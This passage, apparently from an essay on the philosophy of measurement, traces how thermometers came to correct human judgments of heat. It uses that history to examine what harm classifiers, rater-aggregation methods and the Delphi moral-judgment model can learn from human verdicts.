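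The result also depends on what counts as a type. Mercury thermometers fail if they all count as one type, but those made from a single kind of hard glass can agree closely, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris later used four of these as primary standards. Gases raise the same problem. *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century handbook, reports that Regnault's air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed to within about 0.2°C, close to his margin of error. But when an air thermometer read 320.68°C, his sulphur dioxide thermometer read 317.73°C. He could have concluded that gas thermometers fail as a type, but he treated sulphur dioxide as a bad choice of gas.

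That judgment had some support, since sulphur dioxide turns to liquid much more easily than air does. But more precise work showed that the other gases disagreed as well. Pierre Chappuis, working at the Bureau, found that between 0 and 100°C nitrogen thermometers read about 0.01°C higher than hydrogen ones, and that carbon dioxide thermometers differed from nitrogen ones by up to about 0.06°C. These differences were tiny but did not average out. The Bureau settled the matter by choosing the hydrogen thermometer, filled to a stated pressure, as the standard for everyone.

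### Past the end of the scale

All of these checks covered a limited range, and thermometers could go badly wrong outside it. In the 1730s and 1740s the German naturalist Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia. He had no doubt about the reading, because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But the mercury had frozen. Mercury shrinks when it freezes, at about −38°F, so the reading fell far below the real temperature. Gmelin had good reason to trust the instrument over his senses in ordinary weather, but nobody had tested it in such cold.

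At the hot end of the scale, mercury thermometers couldn't measure the heat of a pottery kiln, which is far above mercury's boiling point of about 675°F. The potter Josiah Wedgwood announced a solution in 1782, based on the fact that clay shrinks when it bakes and stays shrunken. He put a small clay piece in the kiln, let it cool, and slid it between two converging rulers. The further in it went, the hotter the kiln had been. He divided his scale into 240 degrees.

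In *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), Wedgwood converted his degrees to Fahrenheit's. He linked the two scales using a piece of silver, measuring how much it expanded between 50°F and the boiling points of water and mercury. In both trials, each division of the silver's gauge equalled about 20°F. Next he heated silver and clay together in a large oven. When the silver indicated 1,370°F, the clay indicated 2¼ of his degrees, and when the silver indicated 1,890°F, the clay indicated 6¼. Four of his degrees therefore covered 520 of Fahrenheit's, or 130 each, and his zero fell at 1,077½°F.

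Wedgwood applied that rate to the whole scale. Cast iron melted at 130 on his scale, so he put its melting point at $1{,}077.5 + 130 \times 130$, or about 17,977°F. The table compares, in degrees Fahrenheit, some of his figures with the range of results NYU lists for other methods and the values accepted now.

| Melting point of | Wedgwood | Other methods | Accepted now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 1,000–2,233 | about 1,763 |
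| Copper | 4,587 | 1,450–2,548 | about 1,984 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 1,301–2,590 | about 1,945 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 1,601–3,479 | 2,100–2,190 |

The silver gauge Wedgwood used to connect his clay scale to Fahrenheit already read too high before he extrapolated from it. His piece of silver was still solid when he measured 1,890°F, although silver melts at 1,763°F. The clay caused most of the error. He had fitted a straight line to two points four degrees apart on the clay scale and extended it to 240, which made each degree equal to 130°F. Between the melting points of silver, at 28 on his scale, and cast iron, at 130, the real temperature rises by only about 400°F, so each degree there was equal to about 4°F.

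Wedgwood did look for another check, using a method Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had recently proposed, which measured a body's heat by the amount of ice it melted. He dropped a clay piece at the temperature of boiling water into a hollow in some ice and weighed the water that ran out. It came to 22 grains the first time, 12 the second and less than three drops the third. He found that some of the melted water was freezing again inside the apparatus, and gave up "to my great mortification".

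The rival methods also had weaknesses. Some experimenters measured the expansion of platinum and had to assume that it expands evenly at high temperatures. Others dropped a hot body into ice or water, which gives its temperature only if its specific heat stays constant. Others timed how long a body took to cool, using a law of cooling that nobody had tested at such temperatures. Air thermometers needed a container that could withstand the heat, and Regnault's comparisons reached only about 340°C. According to Chang, the scales of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly founded as his, and their main strength lay "in their agreement with each other".

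The methods based on metals, gases and ice agreed only loosely. Their figures for cast iron differ by nearly 1,900°F, but all are below 3,500°F, and Wedgwood's is five times the highest of them. His figure could be right only if all three kinds of method gave results thousands of degrees too low. A later conversion of his scale, included in the NYU table, cut each of his degrees to about 63°F. This brought silver down to 1,893°F but still put cast iron at 8,696°F. Other potters and chemists also struggled to make clay pieces that behaved like his. Dalton had already called Wedgwood's numbers "much too large" in 1808, although he was arguing from his own mistaken theory of heat.

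The clay pieces were still useful in a pottery. Wedgwood complained that his kilns often differed greatly in heat without his workmen noticing until the ware came out. A piece that had shrunk more had usually been through a hotter fire, so comparing pieces could show differences the workmen had missed. Wedgwood could correctly judge which kiln was hotter even though his figure for the melting point of iron was wrong by a factor of eight.

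### A scale that needs no particular substance

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called Regnault's air thermometers "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired", but he was dissatisfied with the theory. A degree was still defined by the behavior of a particular gas, and nothing showed that air in particular should define it.

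Thomson turned to Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and gives out the rest to something cold. A reversible engine is an ideal one, with no friction or leakage, that could run equally well backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot. All reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must be equally efficient, whatever they contain. If one were more efficient, it could drive another backwards, and together they would carry heat from cold to hot with no outside work, which nobody has ever seen happen. The efficiency therefore depends only on the two temperatures, so Thomson could use it to define them.

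His version of 1848 defined a degree by the work that an engine could get from heat falling through it. He revised it after James Joule's experiments convinced him that engines turn heat into work, since Carnot had supposed that all the heat passes through. The definition he reached in 1854 makes the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

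A reversible engine running between steam and melting ice that takes in 373 joules of heat gives out 273 and does 100 joules of work. If ice and steam are set 100 degrees apart, ice must melt at about 273 and steam must be at 373. Zero is the temperature at which an engine would give out no heat.

Nobody can build a reversible engine, so nobody could have marked a thermometer using this definition alone. But for an ideal gas, one whose particles do not attract or repel each other, the theory predicts that pressure at constant volume is proportional to absolute temperature. The pressure should rise by a factor of 373/273, or about 1.366, between the freezing and boiling points of water. Regnault had measured a factor of about 1.367 for air at ordinary pressure. Air was evidently close to an ideal gas, but Thomson needed to know how much it differed from one.

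In the 1850s Thomson and Joule forced gases slowly through a porous plug, from high pressure to low, in a pipe that let almost no heat in or out. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature as it went in. If the particles attract each other, the gas cools slightly as they move apart. Air cooled by about a quarter of a degree Celsius for each atmosphere of pressure it lost. Thomson could use measurements like this to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, the difference is at most a few hundredths of a degree. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a later nineteenth-century paper, credits these experiments with establishing that Regnault's thermometers agree in practice with the absolute scale.

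Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, even though they were testing the scale of those thermometers. A small error in that scale mattered little because they needed only a small temperature difference. If the degrees on their thermometer were wrong by 1%, they would have misjudged a quarter-degree cooling by a few thousandths of a degree. The next section explains why it is reasonable to build one standard on another in this way. The theory could also have failed. If air had cooled by tens of degrees, the absolute scale and Regnault's thermometers would have measured noticeably different things, and physicists would have had to choose between them.

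The definition later came to depend less on particular substances. From 1954 to 2019 the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, was defined by the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together. International agreement set it at exactly 273.16 kelvins. Since 20 May 2019 the definition has instead fixed the Boltzmann constant, $k = 1.380649 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. In a simple gas at temperature $T$, the average energy of a particle's motion from place to place is $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$. Laboratories now have to measure the triple point. They also have to measure the boiling point that the Royal Society's committee worked hard to fix, which is about 99.974°C at standard pressure on the current international scale.

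## Why did checks that relied on thermometers count as progress?

Joule and Thomson used ordinary thermometers to find the errors of gas thermometers, and the Royal Society's committee tested the boiling point with thermometers that makers had calibrated at the boiling point. Both groups seem to have assumed part of what they were trying to establish. A developer who trains a classifier on human verdicts and then cites its scores against those verdicts is open to the same objection, and so has reason to learn how the thermometer's users could answer it.

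### A law that nobody could test

NYU's notes give the general form of Chang's problem of nomic measurement, which De Luc had tried to avoid with his mixtures. An experimenter wants to measure a quantity X that she cannot observe directly, so she uses a law, X = f(Y), to infer it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of mercury in a tube. But she cannot find or test f by experiment, because she would already need to know values of X to compare with values of Y.

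Suppose an experimenter marks the tube at melting ice and at boiling water, and let $h$ be the fraction of the distance between the two marks that the mercury has climbed. The simplest law for the temperature $t$ is $t = 100h$. Another is $t = 100h + 20h(1-h)$. Both give 0 degrees at the lower mark and 100 at the upper one, but when the mercury is halfway up, the first gives 50 and the second gives 55. She can't tell which law is right by looking at the tube.

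A good theory of heat would settle how mercury expands. But physicists can't test such a theory without a thermometer they trust, as Chang points out in an interview, the HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. He says these two circles left him "completely stuck", and that this was how his book began.

One way out is to deny that there is anything for f to get right. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes two versions of this view. Percy Bridgman, a physicist, proposed in 1927 to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, so length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly different quantities. Ernst Mach had earlier held that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people choose a standard liquid. Bridgman's version removes the circularity but also rules out correction.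 The two mercury thermometers that Regnault found reading 354 and 360.5 degrees in the same heat would have been correctly measuring different quantities, and Sagredo's hand and his thermoscope could not have disagreed about the wells.

Tal objects to Mach that physicists chose air after detailed experiments on how reproducible the readings of different thermometers were. People can agree to call the temperature of steam 100 degrees, but they can't make thermometers of two kinds of glass give the same readings just by agreeing that they should.

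### Starting from an imperfect standard

Chang's answer is epistemic iteration, which NYU's notes quote him as defining by "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". He took the idea from mathematics. To find the square root of 2 by Newton's method, you start with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replace it with $x - (x^2-2)/2x$. Even a poor first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is right to four decimal places. Chang admits that science has no single rule for getting from each stage to the next, and he leaves it vague how people do it.

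One of Chang's examples comes close to having such a rule. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in also warmed or cooled them. The vessel would make no difference if it started at the mixture's final temperature, but that was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

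Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60°C, and warming the vessel by one degree takes a fifth as much heat as warming the fluids by one degree. If the vessel starts at 50°C, the mixture settles at $(60 + 0.2 \times 50)/1.2$, or 58.3°C. Starting the vessel at 58.3°C gives 59.7°C, and starting it at 59.7°C gives 59.95°C. Each round divides the error by six.

This works even if the thermometer's scale is faulty, because the experimenter uses the thermometer only to match the vessel to the mixture. But it doesn't correct the scale. If the thermometer reads 62 in anything that is really at 60, the readings will settle at 62 however often she repeats the experiment.

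Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress by iteration. In enrichment, people keep the earlier system and add to it, as when they added numbers to the thermoscope's ordering of hot and cold. In self-correction, they change the earlier system because of what they learned by relying on it. For example, Sagredo trusted his thermoscope partly because it agreed with feeling, and then gave up what feeling had suggested about the wells.

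Chang illustrates self-correction with a pair of scratched spectacles. Somebody who needs spectacles to see fine detail can't see the scratches when he takes them off and holds them up, but he can if he puts them on and looks in a mirror. He can see the scratches through the scratched lenses because a few scratches leave most of the image sharp. He may also notice that a smudge on one lens blurs everything he sees through it, including the smudge, and infer that its real edges are sharper than they look. A fault that affected the whole image evenly, such as a faint tint, would be much harder to find this way.

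### Correcting a gas thermometer with its own readings

The most exact case of self-correction is the work of the British physicist Hugh Callendar and the French chemist Henri Le Chatelier in the late nineteenth century, which NYU's notes set out. They wanted to get from the readings of an air thermometer to Thomson's absolute temperature. For an ideal gas, pressure times volume is proportional to absolute temperature, $pv = RT$. For a real gas they wrote

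$$pv = (1-\varphi)RT$$

where $\varphi$ is a small departure from the ideal. They estimated it from Joule and Thomson's porous-plug experiments:

$$\varphi = 0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3$$

Here $p_0$ is standard pressure and $T_0$ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. At standard pressure the departure is about 0.12% at the melting point of ice and 0.05% at the temperature of steam.

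The formula for the correction contains $T$, the quantity they were trying to find. They first used the air thermometer's uncorrected temperature for $T$. That gave a rough $\varphi$, which gave a better $T$, which they could put back into the formula to get a better $\varphi$. Near 50°C, the first round lowers the air thermometer's reading by about 0.017°C, and the second changes the result by less than 0.0001°C.

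The corrections shrink so quickly because $\varphi$ is small. Since the formula cubes the temperature, a 1% error in the temperature makes $\varphi$ about 3% wrong. But $\varphi$ is only 0.07% at 50°C, so the next temperature is wrong by only about 0.002%. With a gas close to turning liquid, $\varphi$ would be far larger and the results might never converge.

Joule and Thomson had stopped after one correction. Strictly, according to the NYU notes, someone has to show that the corrections get smaller for each gas, and that they do so for all gas thermometers, since absolute temperature is not supposed to depend on any particular substance. The second requirement matters because shrinking corrections in one gas show only that its readings settle on some value, as they did at 62 in the mixing experiment. If hydrogen and nitrogen, each with its own correction, settle at the same temperature,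 that is much better evidence.

Chang concludes that "point-by-point justification of each and every step is neither possible nor necessary", so long as each stage improves on the last. This standard could excuse a lot, but he does not think iteration always succeeds. In the interview he calls alchemy "a glorious dead end", a starting point that produced many useful things but had to be abandoned.

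### One property, one value

Regnault's case against mercury needed very little theory. When a test like De Luc's fails, the experimenter can always blame one of its extra assumptions about heat, a point the physicist Pierre Duhem made about experiments in general. Regnault left almost nothing to blame except the thermometer. He did need the principle of single value, which says that a property cannot have two values at the same time and place. Chang applies this principle to every real physical property, not just temperature.

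Chang admits that the principle cannot be proved. It would be a logical contradiction for a bath to have two temperatures only if we had already decided that it can have just one. Experience can't prove the principle either, because when two thermometers disagree in the same bath, everyone blames the thermometers and nobody records two temperatures. Chang thinks we hold such principles because we cannot accept anything that violates them as real. He allows that they may be false, and wants us to state them openly and try to improve them.

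Some cases look like exceptions, such as a lit fluorescent tube. Its electrons have energies corresponding to roughly 11,000 kelvins, while the gas around them is not far above room temperature. An instrument that responds to the electrons will give a very different reading from one that responds to the gas atoms, even though neither is broken. Physicists keep the principle by distinguishing two properties, electron temperature and gas temperature.

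William James settled an argument among his friends in the same way, in a story that Chang retells in *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science*. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Has he gone round the squirrel? He has if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, and he hasn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. A stubborn disagreement between two good instruments, or between an instrument and a person, may therefore mean that one of them is wrong or that one word covers two properties. (Whether harm has a single value is a matter for a later section.)

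### What did the agreement show?

By the 1850s, corrected air thermometers, the theory of heat engines and, over a limited range, mercury thermometers agreed well with one another. Philosophers disagree about what kind of achievement this was.

Chang is a coherentist, which means he thinks that beliefs support one another rather than resting, as foundationalists hold, on some beliefs that need no support. Truth may be the ultimate aim of science, Chang writes, but "it cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", because nobody can compare a reading with the true temperature. He instead defines progress as gaining in qualities that scientists recognise as good, such as consistency, precision and scope. On this view, the thermoscope improved on the hand because its readings were more consistent.

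The standard objection is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be false. Chang replies in his later essay on pragmatism that an activity has to cohere, not just a set of statements. Its parts have to work together well enough to achieve its aim, and nature can prevent this. That is a real constraint, but it depends on the aim. A firm that only wants to remove the comments its raters would remove can succeed completely without learning anything about harm.

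Chang also says that abstract concepts such as absolute temperature have no real values until people have found a successful way of measuring them. This is harder to accept, because Gmelin's reading of −120°F in Siberia was already far too low in the 1730s, when nobody could have given the right figure.

In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts Chang's history and draws a realist conclusion from it. He calls his view fixed point realism and uses "fixed point" more broadly than thermometer makers did, to mean any stable feature of the world with a definite place on a scale. He argues that successful measurement has two characteristics that people cannot produce by agreeing among themselves.

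One sign of progress is convergence, when methods that rest on different theories arrive at the same number. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, called a mole. Jean Perrin got it from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge on one electron by watching oil drops, then divided the known charge on a mole of electrons by that value. With modern values, 96,485 coulombs divided by $1.602 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs gives $6.02 \times 10^{23}$. The jiggling Perrin relied on interfered with Millikan's measurements. Both men assumed that matter is made of particles, so their agreement could not establish this in the way Isaac has in mind, but neither had assumed the value of the constant.

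The other mark is precision, meaning that repeated measurements fall close together. Once experimenters have put the boiling point on a numerical scale, they can't redefine the distance between 100 and 104, as astronomers can redefine "planet" to decide whether Pluto is one. They can only look for vessels and methods that bring the readings closer together, and whether they succeed depends on nature. Precision alone would not be enough, since Sagredo's three thermoscopes agreed closely and were all wrong, but Isaac also requires convergence.

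Isaac tests his view on a hard case from Tal's work. Timekeepers calculate Coordinated Universal Time as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that fitted earlier averages. Tal takes the resulting stability to be primarily a fact about how the instruments behave. Isaac replies that checks against caesium atoms tie the average to something outside the set of clocks. That seems right about clocks, but it depends heavily on the caesium. If a company weighted its raters by how well they matched the crowd, the average could become very stable without being tied to anything outside the crowd.

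A third reading treats agreement as evidence of a common cause. If mercury, air and a platinum wire all rank a hundred objects in the same order, and the ranking also predicts which way heat will flow when any two of the objects touch, that would be an odd coincidence unless a single feature of the objects caused it all. We call that feature "temperature". Coherence then matters as a sign of something else, and people can be more or less confident about what that is. Isaac mentions that Wesley Salmon used a common-cause argument for the existence of atoms, but Isaac wants a firmer conclusion than an inference to the most likely explanation can give.

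He may be asking for too much, because instruments can also agree by tracking different properties that happen to go together. In fog, a thermometer with a wet cloth round its bulb reads the same as a dry one, because hardly any water evaporates from the cloth. Somebody who had used them only in fog would say that they measured the same thing. But in air at 30°C with 20% humidity, the wet one reads about 16°C. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the instruments differ more in design and when people have compared them over a wider range of conditions. The common-cause reading best explains this caveat, and why Regnault's and Thomson's results together were better evidence than either alone.

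### Order, degree and changing the subject

Isaac doesn't count ranking things as measurement, so his argument leaves out Sagredo's thermoscope, which showed little more than which of two things was hotter. Yet Sagredo had good reason to correct people about the wells. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, argues that the only strong reason to believe in facts about how much hotter one thing is than another came from statistical mechanics, the later theory that explains heat by the motion of particles. If so, people were correcting mistakes about which of two things was hotter long before they had a strong reason to believe in degrees. A harm classifier might likewise be right that one act is worse than another even if no number for how bad either act is would mean anything.

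Thalos (2023), in *The Logic of Measurement*, separates whether a quantity belongs on a given scale from whether a particular reading is accurate. If chicken, beef and onion are simply different flavours, we can number them 1, 2 and 3, but adding or averaging the numbers is meaningless, whereas lengths can meaningfully be added and averaged. Thalos is a foundationalist, and argues against Chang and Tal that mathematics and suitable empirical operations can settle the question of scale without any theory of the thing measured. Temperature is an awkward case for this view. Two one-metre rods laid end to end measure two metres, but pouring together two cups of water at 50 degrees does not produce water at 100 degrees.

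Someone who trusted the hand could also object that the thermometer's users meant something different by "warm". Concepts do change as inquiry goes on, as in Chang's example of the atom, which was indivisible by definition until physicists divided it. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory. The wells are an easier case than either, because people who thought the water was warmer in winter would presumably have expected it to melt more ice then too, so they and Sagredo were disagreeing about the same thing.

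### Conditions for a legitimate correction

None of the three readings requires a starting point beyond doubt or a test that uses no thermometers. Their requirements make a short list, and a modest correction doesn't have to meet all of them. Sagredo, for example, had no instrument of a different design to compare with his own, and he could say which season's water was colder but not by how much.

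The list comes from physics, and it may not carry over. Tal doubts that the same kind of iteration can settle whether a questionnaire really measures well-being, since, as the philosopher Anna Alexandrova has argued, ethical considerations bear on that question as much as stability does. With that warning, the history suggests these conditions:

- The instrument and the people it corrects are answering the same question. Otherwise both may be right.
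- The instrument agrees with people where they find it easiest to judge, as thermoscopes did about January and August.
- Its readings depend on the property itself, by a route that does not run through the judgments in dispute. Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, traces the authority of experience to an unbroken physical connection with the thing observed, which an instrument can have without any human sense organ.
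- It gives the same reading whenever the situation is the same, and so do other instruments of its type.
- Instruments of a different design, with different likely faults, could have disagreed with it and don't, in conditions like those of the disputed case. Gmelin's thermometer was sound until the mercury froze.
- There is some reason to think that people go wrong in this kind of case in particular, as the three bowls of water gave for hands that had just been somewhere hot or cold.

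## What can training on verdicts remove from them, and what does it keep?

Mercury expands with heat regardless of what anyone feels. If every Venetian had lost the feeling in both hands in the winter of 1615, the air in Sagredo's thermoscope would still have shrunk in the cold, and the instrument would still have given its lower reading in the wells. A harm classifier's scores, by contrast, depend on the raters' verdicts. If a developer reverses the verdict on every example of caning and trains the same model again, the new classifier will score caning the opposite way, even though the effects of caning haven't changed.

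The main weakness of the thermometer analogy is that a classifier's scores depend on the judgments in dispute. The labels contain information about harm only where raters noticed it. Still, training does not copy verdicts one at a time, and a classifier can end up more accurate than the raters it learned from, depending on the kind of errors they made.

### The score with the lowest penalty

Suppose a large number of raters judge the same text $x$, and a fraction $q$ of them call it harmful. Averaged over their labels, the penalty for a score of $p$ is

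$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $(p-q)/[p(1-p)]$. It is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the penalty is lowest at $p = q$. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, training therefore drives the score towards $P(\text{label = harmful} \mid x)$, the probability that a rater from this pool would call the text harmful. As Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, such a model could at best give a developer roughly what a poll of the same population would have shown.

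Suppose a comment is harmful but only 20% of raters notice. A score of 0.2 gives an average penalty of 0.50, while a score of 0.95, which would be much nearer the truth, gives 2.41. Training therefore pushes the model away from the better score, and pushes harder the closer that score is to 1.

Training can, however, remove random error. Suppose raters get one verdict in five wrong, with no pattern to their mistakes. Harmful comments then receive the label "harmful" 80% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time. An ideal classifier would score them 0.8 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would sort every comment correctly. One label per comment can be enough, because the model in effect pools verdicts on similar comments.

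Real models never have enough examples to learn a separate answer for every text, and this can help them. Suppose raters in 1850 judged thousands of cases in which a strong person struck a weak one and called nearly all of them harmful, but called a handful of canings harmless. A model might score caning as harmful because it resembles the other cases. If the raters could name no relevant difference, the model would have exposed an inconsistency in their verdicts, but only because it had seen so few canings. After ten thousand examples, it would have learned the exception, and a developer would have recorded an improvement. Perspective's high score for "I am a gay man" also came from applying a pattern to cases where it did not belong, so nobody can assume that a score is a correction when it departs from the raters' verdicts in this way.

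### Pooling can make an error worse

Developers often ask several raters about each example and keep the majority's answer. If five raters each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5 = 0.058$$

Pooling has cut the error from 20% to 5.8%, and with nine raters it falls to 2.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet described the general pattern in a 1785 theorem, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) sets out. If voters are independent and each does better than chance, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

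Now suppose each rater misses one kind of harm 80% of the time. By the same calculation, a majority vote of five raters misses it in 94.2% of cases, and a majority vote of nine misses it in 98.0%. A developer who hired more raters to improve the labels would make them less accurate for this kind of harm, and the growing agreement would look like a sign of quality.

Training on individual verdicts instead of majority labels preserves some information about harms that most raters overlook. If raters call ordinary small talk harmful 5% of the time and an overlooked harm harmful 20% of the time, a classifier trained on every verdict can score them 0.05 and 0.2. This ranks the harm above the small talk, whereas majority labels would put nearly all of both in the same class. But a mildly rude joke that 40% of raters call harmful would score 0.4, higher than the overlooked harm. The verdicts alone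 don't show whether a score of 0.2 reflects a serious harm that most people overlook or a trivial one that bothers a few.

### Finding the bad raters without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do better when nobody knows the right answers. They were working with patient histories, in which different doctors recorded different things about the same patient.

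The method starts with provisional answers, such as those from a majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rate by counting how often they depart from those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This resembles Chang's epistemic iteration.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the method overrules the majority. The example is recast here as verdicts on a comment, with 20% of all comments assumed to be harmful.

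| Rater | Calls a harmful comment harmful | Calls a harmless comment harmful | Verdict on this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

If the comment is harmful, the chance of this pattern of verdicts is $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10$, or 0.00975. If it is harmless, the chance is $0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80$, or 0.0768. The probability that the comment is harmful is only 11%, even though two of the three raters said it was, partly because A and B raise many false alarms and C seldom misses a harmful comment.

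It may seem like magic that error rates can come out of verdicts alone. The information lies in how often raters agree. In the simplest case, each rater has a single accuracy $a$, the same for harmful and harmless comments. Write $b = 2a-1$, so that a coin-tosser has $b = 0$ and a perfect rater has $b = 1$. If raters 1 and 2 err independently, the proportion of comments on which they agree, $A_{12}$, satisfies $2A_{12}-1 = b_1b_2$. With three raters there are three such equations, and

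$$b_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first and second will agree on 74% of comments, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Putting those agreement rates into the formula gives $b_1 = 0.8$, which corresponds to the first rater's accuracy of 90%, without using an answer key.

The square root can be positive or negative, though. Raters who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The method must therefore also assume that raters are mostly right, and Passonneau and Carpenter accept that it cannot separate truth from lies if too many raters always give the wrong answer. Honest raters can also be mostly wrong about one kind of harm, for example if they miss it 80% of the time. Because the method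 estimates each rater's reliability over all comments together, their accuracy on plain insults gives those mistakes more weight.

The equations also fail if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B are each right 70% of the time but always give the same verdict, perhaps because they learned the job from the same person. C works alone and is right 90% of the time, so A and B each agree with C on 66% of comments. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for A and B and 66% for C, so the best rater appears to be the worst. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in medicine, where the accuracy of two observers with linked errors is overestimated and that of an independent third is underestimated. This is especially damaging when the aim is to correct shared error, because a rater who notices what the others miss will look unreliable.

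How much dependent errors matter in practice varies. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three medical tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when errors are not independent. Torrance‐Rynard's *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* reports that the bias is often fairly small. It can be more serious when the condition is rare and the tests raise many false alarms. In comment moderation, harmful comments may well be rare and false alarms common.

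Panels of language models show how strong the dependence can be. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation $\bar\varphi$ between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

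$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\bar\varphi} = 2.18$$

The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right in only 90.9% of cases. The Dawid-Skene method and other established ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap. (A "mistake" here means a departure from the human majority, so these figures measure how far the models err together by that standard and no other.)

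Newer methods are designed to account for the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a case where two of three model judges share training data and tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A calculation that assumes independence picks the opposite label from one that accounts for the link, even with the correct error rate for each judge. *JABER* (2026) describes another method, CARE, which is meant to separate the quality of an answer from outside factors that influence several judges at once. These methods are useful when only some judges share a fault, because those judges stand out from the rest, which can't happen if every rater shares it.

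### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an ambitious attempt to learn moral judgment from verdicts. Users could type in a situation and get back a short judgment, such as that "helping a friend" is good and "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe starting with UNICORN, a version of the language model T5 with 11 billion adjustable numbers and extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers.

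Delphi did well by the crowd's standard. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), it scored 92.8% on situations it had not seen, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any examples to imitate. Delphi could also adjust to context. It rated ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as fine after a fight with that friend.

The model also made mistakes that few raters would have made. It labelled genocide wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay, and it labelled practising the drums okay at 12:15 in the afternoon but rude at 12:30. Better training might remove these ordinary model failures without correcting any error the raters shared.

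Delphi may have kept the outlook of its raters, crowd workers who were mostly white, educated Americans. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to compare people's moral views. Delphi ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, and personal autonomy above community and religion, which is broadly what surveys find among younger Americans. Fraser and colleagues had predicted this result from what they knew of the raters. But they did not compare Delphi with a copy trained on another population's verdicts, so T5's earlier training could have produced some of the resemblance.

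Talat and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce what one population thought at one time, and that the average opinion is no substitute for ethics. They contrast moral judgment with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but they regard it as a category error to treat morality as the same sort of question. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share, and to the defence of slavery in the nineteenth century. A Delphi trained on those populations would have learned those views. They add that people change such views through debate, in which a model cannot take part.

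In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion and does not endorse it. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has published the moral views of thousands of people since 1981 without telling anybody to adopt them. They also argue that conflicting verdicts can be a useful starting point, because scientists and moral philosophers both begin with conflicting data and work towards consistency. Talat and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with a survey and argued that a system which returns "it's wrong" is making a moral judgment whatever its developers intend.

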